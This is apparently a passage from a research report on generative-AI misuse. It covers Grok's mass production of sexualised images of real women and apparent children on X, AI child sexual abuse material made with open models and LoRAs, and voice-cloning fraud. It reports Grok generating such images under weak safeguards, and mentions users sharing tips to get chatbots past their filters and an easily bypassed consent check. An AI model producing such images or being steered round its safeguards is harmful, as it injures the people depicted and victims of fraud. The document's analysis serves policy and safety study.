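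Neither case includes a count of images. But in both, people made an effort to get past a hosted service's safeguards even though they could have run Stable Diffusion for free. Perhaps the hosted model followed instructions better, or the people had no suitable graphics card.

### Grok's image editing on X

People could misuse Grok without stolen credentials or careful wording. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images on the site. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a short request, and Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture. The person who posted the photograph did not have to agree or even know. A few days before the announcement, a growing number of users had found that Grok would make clothes transparent on request, according to a timeline by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Live Coverage*.

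On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's output then jumped from 311,762 images over nine days to more than 4.4 million over the next nine. Many users asked for women in bikinis or less, and some asked for scenes of violence. The targets included actresses, politicians and people with ordinary accounts. One 23-year-old student found that two strangers had altered a picture of her with her boyfriend, first removing him and putting her in a bikini, then replacing the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no response.

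Musk first reacted with a laughing emoji. On 3 January he said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X made its first real change on 8 or 9 January by limiting image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal.

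With these limits in place, Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits applied only to X. A day later, reporters at several outlets found that Grok's separate app and website would still make realistic nudes of real people. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, Apple and Google kept the app in their stores even though they had removed similar nudify apps from other developers.

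In June, Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, and xAI removed them, as IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). These findings show that the safeguards still fail, but not how often.

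### What the counts measured

The three-million figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made and posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which they reviewed by hand. These scale up to about 23,000. Sampling error could shift the larger estimate by only about 1%. The smaller estimate is based on so few images that it could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the researchers judged every age correctly.

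The study's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. An image counted if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach photograph would qualify. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell which images were edits of a real photograph and which Grok had generated from a description. They also could not check whether the people shown had consented or whether the original was already sexual. Some performers who post erotic pictures of themselves use X, and a few may have used Grok on their own photographs. The three million figure is therefore not a count of NCII. It also leaves out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where the restrictions were weaker.

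The figure for children has become less accurate as people repeat it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition of such material because the Center's definition includes swimwear.

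Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and got a lower total than the Center. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Leaving out men and children explains part of the gap, and their more cautious method probably explains much of the rest.

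Smaller studies produced other figures. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around Christmas and found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, Computer Weekly reported. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, looked specifically for images that seemed non-consensual. According to Indicator, it found roughly one a minute on 31 December, which it called a conservative estimate. That is far below 190 a minute, but Copyleaks used a stricter test, counted only the images it could observe, and did so on a day when the surge was still building. All these counts are consistent with a very large number of sexualised pictures of real women, but they don't show how many women Grok users targeted.

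### How Grok compares with other sites

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 images an hour from Grok's account that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour. Bloomberg published her results, which also ran in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

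That wording is ambiguous. The heise online article *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* gives 79 as the total for all five sites, which would make Grok's count about 85 times their combined count. If 79 is the average for each site, Grok's count was about 17 times their combined count. Oh's count for Grok is also lower than the Center's average of about 11,400 an hour, so the two probably collected different sets of posts.

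On either reading, people published far more of these pictures on X that day than anywhere else. But Grok didn't necessarily make more of them than nudify apps did, because apps give pictures to their users and don't need to publish them. The 181 nudify and similar sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey together averaged 40 million visitors a month over the same winter. If one in five visitors made a single image, the sites would have roughly matched Grok's pace during its worst 11 days, and they would have continued after Grok's surge ended. Their pictures are also typically nudes, while many of Grok's showed people in swimwear.

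Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people until it closed in 2025, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak. Making a video takes more work than typing a one-line request for a picture, so the gap between 43,000 videos and Grok's 1.8 million pictures mostly reflects how little effort Grok required.

### Why Grok produced so many

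The lawyer Carrie Goldberg, who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok made such images unusually easy to generate because it was free and connected to "a built-in distribution system". Someone who uses a nudify site has to find a picture of the victim, upload it, and decide whether to risk sharing the result. On X, the victim's picture was already there, and Grok published the altered version where the victim and other users could see it. Those users could also see that the request had worked.

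The timing supports this explanation, because the number of people using Grok for this purpose rose and fell with attention and price while its ability to edit pictures stayed much the same. X users had the editing feature from 24 December, which covers most of the nine days in which Grok posted 311,762 images. Volume then rose 14-fold after new publicity, including from Musk, but without any announced improvement in the model. It fell again once X charged for access, although paying users could still undress people.

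Grok's weak safeguards made all this possible. ChatGPT refused when Bloomberg asked it to put a real person in sexualised clothing. Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with "a good-faith effort" to prevent such images and called xAI "more of a free-for-all". Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. The other companies' filters also fail sometimes. Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X* that Reddit users share tips for getting general-purpose chatbots to make non-consensual images. But having to find such tips deters many people, and in early January X users could get these images with a plain request.

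It is less clear that xAI needed a frontier image model. Hobbyist software could undress a person in a photograph in 2019, and Stable Diffusion users could do it more convincingly from 2022. Newer models let people edit a picture with one ordinary sentence, without marking the clothing by hand, which probably helped a joke format spread to people with no technical interest. But other companies' image editors had the same ability, and there was no comparable surge on their services.

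Grok's history also suggests that the operator's choices mattered more than the model. In August 2024 Grok's pictures came from Flux, the same family of image models that Civitai users were adapting to imitate celebrities. A reporter for Fortune (2024) asked Grok several times for a nude image of Taylor Swift and got a clothed one each time. xAI later moved to its own image models, and by late 2025 it was offering a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. Its service later came to grant requests like the reporter's to anyone.

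It is hard to know how many of these images people would have made elsewhere if Grok had blocked them. A determined harasser could have used a nudify site, but many of Grok's users seem to have been joining a public craze. Probably few of them would have sought out a specialist site and then posted the result under their own accounts. If so, Grok added a good deal of harm, even though the underlying ability was years old.

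Because Grok is a hosted service, X was able to reduce the flow of new images within a day by changing who could use the feature. Stability AI has no such control over the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded. X had less control over the images it had already published. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, and some images stayed available through direct links after X had removed the posts.

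### Regulators and courts

Governments reacted within days, but final decisions have taken much longer. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, and French prosecutors promised to investigate.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, and the regulator had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a flaw that had let some unverified accounts see pornography, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection regulator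 is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of 3 December the investigation had not concluded. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission does not enforce existing ones. X also refused a June 2025 request for data from Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to study how nudify tools spread on the platform. The Commission fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

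xAI challenged Minnesota's law against nudification services. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and allows fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, although the Justice Department sided with xAI, as Raw Story reported in *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The law's exemption for tools that require substantial skill is unlikely to protect a service that undresses people in photos on a one-line request.

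Private plaintiffs are testing in court whether an AI company is liable for what its model makes. A federal judge in California has refused to pause or move to Texas a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly allows abusive images and uses them to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok, as Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. In July xAI sued a user over such material, according to Techdirt. That suit fits Musk's position that the person who writes the request is responsible.

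American platforms usually have a strong defence in such cases, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from liability for what their users publish. Goldberg argues that it should not protect X here, since Grok creates the image itself. A British case raises a similar issue under privacy and data protection law. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in June over sexualised images and a video that users had prompted Grok to make of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. In July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent more of them, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok allowed users to make the images.

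## Child sexual abuse material

People who deliberately make and trade child sexual abuse material mostly avoid services like Grok, although Grok's output around New Year 2026 included sexualised images that appeared to show children. Of the documented kinds of misuse, theirs is the most clearly linked to open-weight models. Below, AI CSAM means child sexual abuse material made or altered with generative AI.

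Most of the evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which is legally allowed to search for such material and assess it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) combines counts from the IWF hotline with what its analysts read on offenders' forums.

### What the IWF has counted

The IWF began monitoring AI in early 2023. For its first study, published that October, analysts spent a month examining one forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. They found nearly 3,000 AI images that broke British law. The later figures cover everything the analysts assessed in a given period, so they are not comparable with the first.

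| Period | Reports with realistic AI CSAM | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 6,310 | not given |

The IWF assessed 8,029 images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The increase of more than 26,000% in videos from 2024 attracted the most attention, but the combined total rose by only about a seventh. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that still images fell by about a third.

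*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 with 4,512 in all of 2025, a 2025 total slightly lower than the subtraction gives. The increase is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The 2026 figure is a little below the total for all of 2024, though it covers only six months.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that its totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. The number of reports rose 154% in 2025, far more than the number of files. The average report contained about 36 files in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so finding a few large collections can considerably change a year's total.

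The IWF also thinks new open video models contributed to the rise in videos. Developers released several in 2025, and analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately. It seemed to them that people who had been making still images switched to video. The IWF does not record such switches, but the fall in still images is consistent with this.

The timing also suggests that open models mattered. Companies already had realistic video generators on their own servers in 2024, when the IWF found 13 AI videos all year. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the IWF found 1,286 in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period a year earlier. That leaves more than 2,100 of the year's total for the second half. A change in how much the IWF searched could explain part of this rise, but not why the videos also looked so much better. The fully synthetic ones flickered and moved jerkily in mid-2024,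 but by the end of 2025 analysts often could see no flaw beyond slight blurring.

Better quality also makes AI material harder to count. Analysts record a file as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may record the most convincing fakes as photographs. This method could also overstate the share made with open models, because metadata sometimes lists the model and LoRAs used.

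### Why offenders prefer open models

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for making AI CSAM because they accept any request and run on the offender's own computer, where no company moderates or logs their use. Offenders can also train them further on abuse images they already have.

Offenders who use open models give up some quality. The IWF puts these models several months behind the best hosted ones, although the gap is narrowing. Offenders therefore benefit from advances that companies made first, but they generally wait until they can run something similar in private. In an early case in March 2023, about seven months after Stable Diffusion's release, the IWF discovered that members of dark-web forums were widely sharing a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image generator, according to the Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

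Forum rules are the most direct evidence of this preference. IWF analysts have seen offenders advise one another not to use cloud-based models such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and some forums ban members who try. Members say they worry that a company could keep their data and identify them. Fear of being logged therefore seems to deter this group even where a service's refusals are weak. By contrast, many people who used Grok to digitally undress women on X did so publicly from their own accounts.

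The IWF does not publish the share of files that came from each model, whereas Cui and colleagues did so for sexual deepfakes on 4chan. Dark-web forums also attract people who try hard to stay anonymous, so their rules are weak evidence about less careful offenders. A forum's ban on hosted models also suggests that some of its members had tried them. Even so, the forum rules, the shared models and the timing of the rise in videos all point towards open models.

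The IWF gives two different accounts of how much skill offenders need. In one, they use powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master, while in the other, a single app produces abusive images with almost no effort. Both are plausible if the first describes committed producers who run open models themselves and the second describes casual users who rely on a service someone else built.

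### Why LoRA files are hard to remove

In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 specialised models on one dark-web forum. Some imitated identified abuse victims, child actors or other children with a public profile, and others produced particular kinds of sexual content. The Home Office describes a separate web page that links to models of 128 named victims.

Many such models are LoRAs, which are small files that modify a base model, usually a general image generator that many people have for ordinary reasons. Removing a LoRA from a website prevents new downloads from that address but does not affect the copies people already have. The files are small enough to share easily, including through encrypted networks that hotlines cannot monitor. They also work offline, so no platform can switch them off.

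LoRAs also weaken one of the main defences against abuse images. Platforms find known images by comparing a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with a list of hashes from earlier cases. This works when people share the same picture repeatedly, but a LoRA can generate any number of new pictures, and each is missing from the list until someone finds and assesses it. Image matching doesn't detect the LoRA itself either, because it is not a picture.

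Survivors' abuse can continue in a new form after the original offender has stopped. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her as a young child. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have used those photographs to train LoRAs that are free to download.

Hotlines see only some of these models. Some forum threads for sharing them have drawn tens of thousands of views, but the IWF expects far more models to exist on private devices and in closed groups.

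### Abuse images in training data

Some abuse images entered AI training data without an offender putting them there. LAION-5B, the dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, listed links to more than five billion pictures on the public web, with their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that probably led to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed over 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Models already trained on the old list stayed in circulation.

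It is less clear how much these images contributed to what the models could do. They made up fewer than one in a million entries, although repeated copies of one picture can have a disproportionate influence. A model also doesn't need abuse images to produce AI CSAM. The IWF explains that a model can combine what it has learned about children's appearance and about sexual activity unless effective safeguards prevent it.

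Removing illegal images from training data is therefore necessary but not enough. A more thorough approach would keep adult sexual content out of any model that can depict children. Stability AI tried to filter out adult content for Stable Diffusion 2, but many users stayed with the earlier version. An offender can also undo some of the filtering by training an open model on abuse images. For the material the IWF finds today, this later training probably matters more than the few thousand links in LAION-5B.

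Companies that train their own models on web data face the same problem. Amazon says that before training, it removed everything its scan of web data had flagged, and that it knows of no case in which its models generated child sexual abuse material.

### Evidence that points to hosted services

NCMEC, the American clearing house, received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, about 7% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that its *The work never stops* gives for the year. The AI-related reports seem at first to contradict the IWF's account, because many reports to NCMEC come from technology companies.

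About three-quarters of the AI-related reports come from Amazon's scan of its training data and concern nothing that a user generated. Amazon has since retracted nearly all of these as false positives. An earlier explanation had also proved wrong. Stanford CIS had relayed a Bloomberg report that every one of Amazon's reports flagged a known image of a real victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* sorts the rest as follows:

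| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool or altering one, with no prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
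| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to classify | more than 133,000 |

Excluding training data, these categories total about 318,000 reports, nearly five times the 67,000 in 2024. More than 180,000 of them describe someone making, trying to make, altering or possessing the material. Hosted services probably account for many of these reports, since a company can report only what it sees.

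The number does not show that hosted services produced 180,000 abuse images, because a report of an attempt may describe a request that the service refused. The largest category covers files that users put into an AI tool, and without the prompt it is often impossible to tell what they wanted or whether they got it. The IWF counts files in circulation, while NCMEC mostly counts behaviour that companies noticed, so comparing their totals cannot show which kind of model people misuse more.

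Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff reviewing files labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. A company whose own model made an image should usually know that AI was involved, so many of these files may have come from elsewhere and reached NCMEC through platforms where people shared them. Companies may also just have neglected to fill in the relevant part of the form.

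The Grok cases, some of which have led to arrests, are stronger evidence that hosted models matter too. In January 2026 the IWF told the BBC that its analysts had found sexualised images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. One user had then used another tool, not made by xAI, to turn such an image into a more extreme one. Some forum members evidently ignore the usual advice, and a hosted model can produce images that users then alter with other tools.

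Companion chatbots are another exception, at least in how people get access. In 2025 the IWF found sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and generated illegal images alongside the chat. People had reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Users need no technical skill, and the operators could in principle block every illegal request. But the IWF does not identify the models these sites use. They could be altered open models, a company's hosted model or a mixture.

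Nudify tools probably affect more children than any dark-web forum. The IWF cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Those responsible are often other children. In South Korea, where such images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

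British children can use a service called Report Remove to ask for help taking down sexual images of themselves. It had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). These children rarely know which tool made the image. If the tools resemble those researchers have identified in adult cases, most use open models behind a hosted website. A teenager who uses such a site has no reason to care about local control or logs, so the IWF's explanation of why offenders choose open models applies to the site's operator instead.

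### Laws against the tools

Making, possessing or sharing AI CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model built to produce it was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence would cover a LoRA file or a website built for this purpose.

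Someone who trains a LoRA to make abuse images would commit the offence, as would someone who knowingly keeps or shares the file. A platform that unknowingly hosted the file would not, provided it removed it promptly on finding out. The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. A company that publishes a general image model with poor safeguards would therefore usually fall outside the offence.

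That choice protects legitimate open-model development, but it leaves the original developer with little legal reason to prevent later misuse. Another part of the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing their capabilities. The IWF welcomes this but notes that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release. It wants binding rules requiring AI products to be safe by design.

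Press reports suggest that the British offence covering abuse-image generators is already in force, but official documents do not confirm this. The Act became law on 29 April 2026 without bringing the offence into force. In May the Home Office wrote that specialised models were "not currently illegal". According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, only certain provisions of the Act started on 29 June. In late August the government's online statute book still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. InternetUA's October article reports a government representative as saying that Britain had banned such models, but it gives no start date. The Home Office's police guidance of 15 October covers separate offences for nudification tools. Scotland and Northern Ireland may start their versions of the offence on different dates.

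In March 2026 the United States had no federal law specifically against abuse-image generators, according to the IWF, although 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material. Federal prosecutors can prosecute AI images of a real child under child abuse laws, and wholly invented ones under obscenity laws. But a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material. People who run a model at home and share nothing are already the hardest offenders to detect, and this ruling could make some of them harder to prosecute.

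The European Union is negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed for AI CSAM. Member states' governments have proposed an exemption for personal use, which the IWF regards as a potential loophole. In October the IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act. Differences between national laws have already hampered police. In February 2025 Europol coordinated an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed wholly AI-generated abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25, but Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

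## Voice-cloning fraud and automated scams

Scammers who clone voices seem to rely mainly on cheap hosted services from specialist companies. These companies are much smaller than the frontier developers, and their models need far less computing power than frontier models. Scammers can also download open-weight voice models. Investigators rarely find out which tool a scammer used, because a phone call usually leaves them little to examine.

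### How voice cloning works

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how the company's voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, learns to turn text into speech. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts and learns to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. The recordings come from different speakers, so it also learns how voices, accents and speaking styles vary.

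To copy a new voice, a user gives Voice Engine a 15-second recording and the text to be spoken. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that person would say those words. Many image generators use this technique, called diffusion. Voice Engine needs no further training for each new speaker, so copying a voice takes even less work than making a LoRA of someone's face.

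Training a voice-cloning model also takes much less compute than training a frontier language model. The user supplies the words, so a speech model has to learn how text sounds but not how to reason, recall facts or write code. OpenAI has not published Voice Engine's training compute, but its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) calls it "a small model". The programmer James Betker trained Tortoise, an open voice-cloning model released in 2022, on a home server with eight consumer graphics cards. Even if those cards had run constantly for a year, they would have performed less than a hundredth of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A compute threshold set for language models therefore doesn't cover voice cloning.

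Fifteen seconds of speech is easy to find. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at the American product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, told a US Senate subcommittee that scammers can take a sample from a relative's social media videos (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025).

### Cases from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 news broke that the managing director of a British energy company had wired about $240,000 to Hungary, believing he was speaking to his boss. The Washington Post wrote in its headline that thieves had "reportedly" used voice-mimicking software, and Brookman names no product in describing the case. A skilled human impersonator might also have fooled the director. If the thieves did use AI, they did so about a year before OpenAI released GPT-3, so this kind of fraud did not require powerful language models.

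The tool is known in one prominent case, though the aim there was to influence an election, not to steal money. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Brookman reports that a political consultant and a magician made the imitation with ElevenLabs, a hosted voice-cloning service. He cites press reports about the two men and an analysis of the call by Pindrop, an audio security company, to identify the software used.

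The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) for faking the caller ID. When the FCC (2024) first proposed the fine, it described the cloned voice prominently but based the penalty on "apparent spoofing violations".

In early 2024, the British engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million, about a hundred times what the energy company lost. An employee in its Hong Kong office transferred the money after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Public accounts of the fraud do not identify the software. Because the criminals also faked video, the case provides little evidence of what a cloned voice could have achieved alone.

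By spring 2025, according to Brookman, scammers could change both their face and voice during a live call, so they could answer questions instead of playing a prepared recording. Criminal groups abroad were already using such tools in romance scams against Americans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another political case, in which videos from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload combined real footage of journalists with invented speech in what sounded like their own voices. Google's analysts call the voice cloning "suspected", so even the use of AI is unconfirmed.

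Most victims are less prominent, and their cases are harder to verify. In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the United States whether they had received a call imitating someone they knew. One respondent had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work and still believed a caller who sounded like a nephew. Another went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam.

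These stories show how convincing the calls were, but they don't establish that AI was involved. Scammers posed as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, and a frightened listener may mistake a roughly similar voice for a relative's. Families seldom have a recording of a live call. The Biden call was easier to trace because it was a recorded message sent to many people, which left analysts a copy to study.

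Brookman says that criminals used commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap, in "the vast majority" of the AI scams he describes. This is plausible, because a web page is easier to use than a downloaded model. But he does not identify the tool in most cases, so some of the callers could have been running open-weight models.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT from September 2023 and offered six preset voices to outside developers that November. Professional actors recorded the samples for these voices. Users could make these voices read any text but could not upload someone else's voice.

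In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a small group of partners was testing custom voices, but it would not release the feature widely because of the risk of misuse. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Before any broad release, it wanted a way to verify that speakers had knowingly added their own voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

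OpenAI had probably considered selling Voice Engine. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had applied to trademark the name just over a week before the announcement. In June 2024 OpenAI said that Voice Engine was still not widely available and that GPT-4o, its newer model that could produce speech directly, would also use only preset voices.

OpenAI's caution did not keep voice cloning from the public, since the Biden robocall came two months before the company's announcement. OpenAI seemed to expect the technology to spread regardless. It urged banks to stop using customers' voices to verify identity, and said people should prepare for synthetic voices "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

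Keeping voice cloning out of ChatGPT may still have prevented some harm. Grok users made sexual images in huge numbers partly because xAI had given a mass audience an ability that already existed. ChatGPT's audience was also large, and a cloning feature there would have reached many people who would never look for a specialist service. Professional scammers had less need of it because they already had other suppliers.

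### Consumer Reports' test of consent checks

The companies that did sell voice cloning to the public varied widely in their precautions. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported a test of six products. Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio as a scammer might.

Testers easily cloned voices with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked users only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required a recording of a specific phrase, which is harder to supply if the speaker has not agreed. However, IT Brew (2025) reported that, according to Consumer Reports, users could easily get around Descript's check.

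The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked customers for only a name, an email address or both, which a criminal can invent. Resemble AI was therefore the only one of the six that both required a spoken phrase and asked for more than these details.

The Consumer Reports test showed that in early 2025 an ordinary user could clone a stranger's voice with little effort on several well-known services. Consumer Reports chose the six products to represent a range of practices, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of the industry lacks consent checks. The test also did not measure how often criminals use these services.

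Because these models run on the companies' servers, they could add stronger safeguards. Consumer Reports recommended requiring each speaker to read a unique script, collecting credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer, and blocking phrases common in scams. A unique script is a stronger check than a fixed phrase because a scammer is unlikely to find a recording of the victim reading it. However, a clone made with another tool might be able to read the script.

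### What the loss figures show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first in the series to count AI-related complaints separately. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the totals for all complaints at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related cases therefore made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

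| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million |
| All AI-related complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. In these schemes, criminals use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations or to make videos in which a celebrity recommends an investment. Brookman mentions a person who reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a fake endorsement by Elon Musk.

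Victims lose much less to the calls that most people associate with voice cloning, "distress scams" in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble. The FBI puts these losses at just over $5 million, about one dollar in every 4,000 that people reported losing to online crime. Voice cloning is also used in some cases of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or other trusted contact to obtain a payment. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise involved AI, but the average loss was about $224,000, close to what the British energy company lost in 2019.

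The figures also provide little evidence that older people bear an unusually large share of AI fraud losses. Those aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses, compared with 37% of all losses reported to the FBI.

None of these numbers measures how much fraud depends on AI. According to PPC Land, the FBI applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned AI. Many victims would not know that a machine wrote a message or imitated a voice. Others may suspect AI where there was none, or mention it because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading product.

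Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about 7% of investment fraud losses, which the FBI takes as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved. But the share would also be low if most investment fraudsters did not use AI. The true share of losses that involved AI could therefore be well above or below 4.3%. The share that criminals could not have stolen without AI is smaller than that true share, since many of these frauds also work with human callers and writers. The series began in 2025, so there is no trend yet, and the figures do not show which models criminals used.

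### Scams that use hosted language models

Voice cloning helps a scammer impersonate a particular person, and a language model can replace the staff who keep victims talking. Brookman cites research in which freely available AI services cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. At that price, a scammer can afford to write to people who weren't previously worth the effort.

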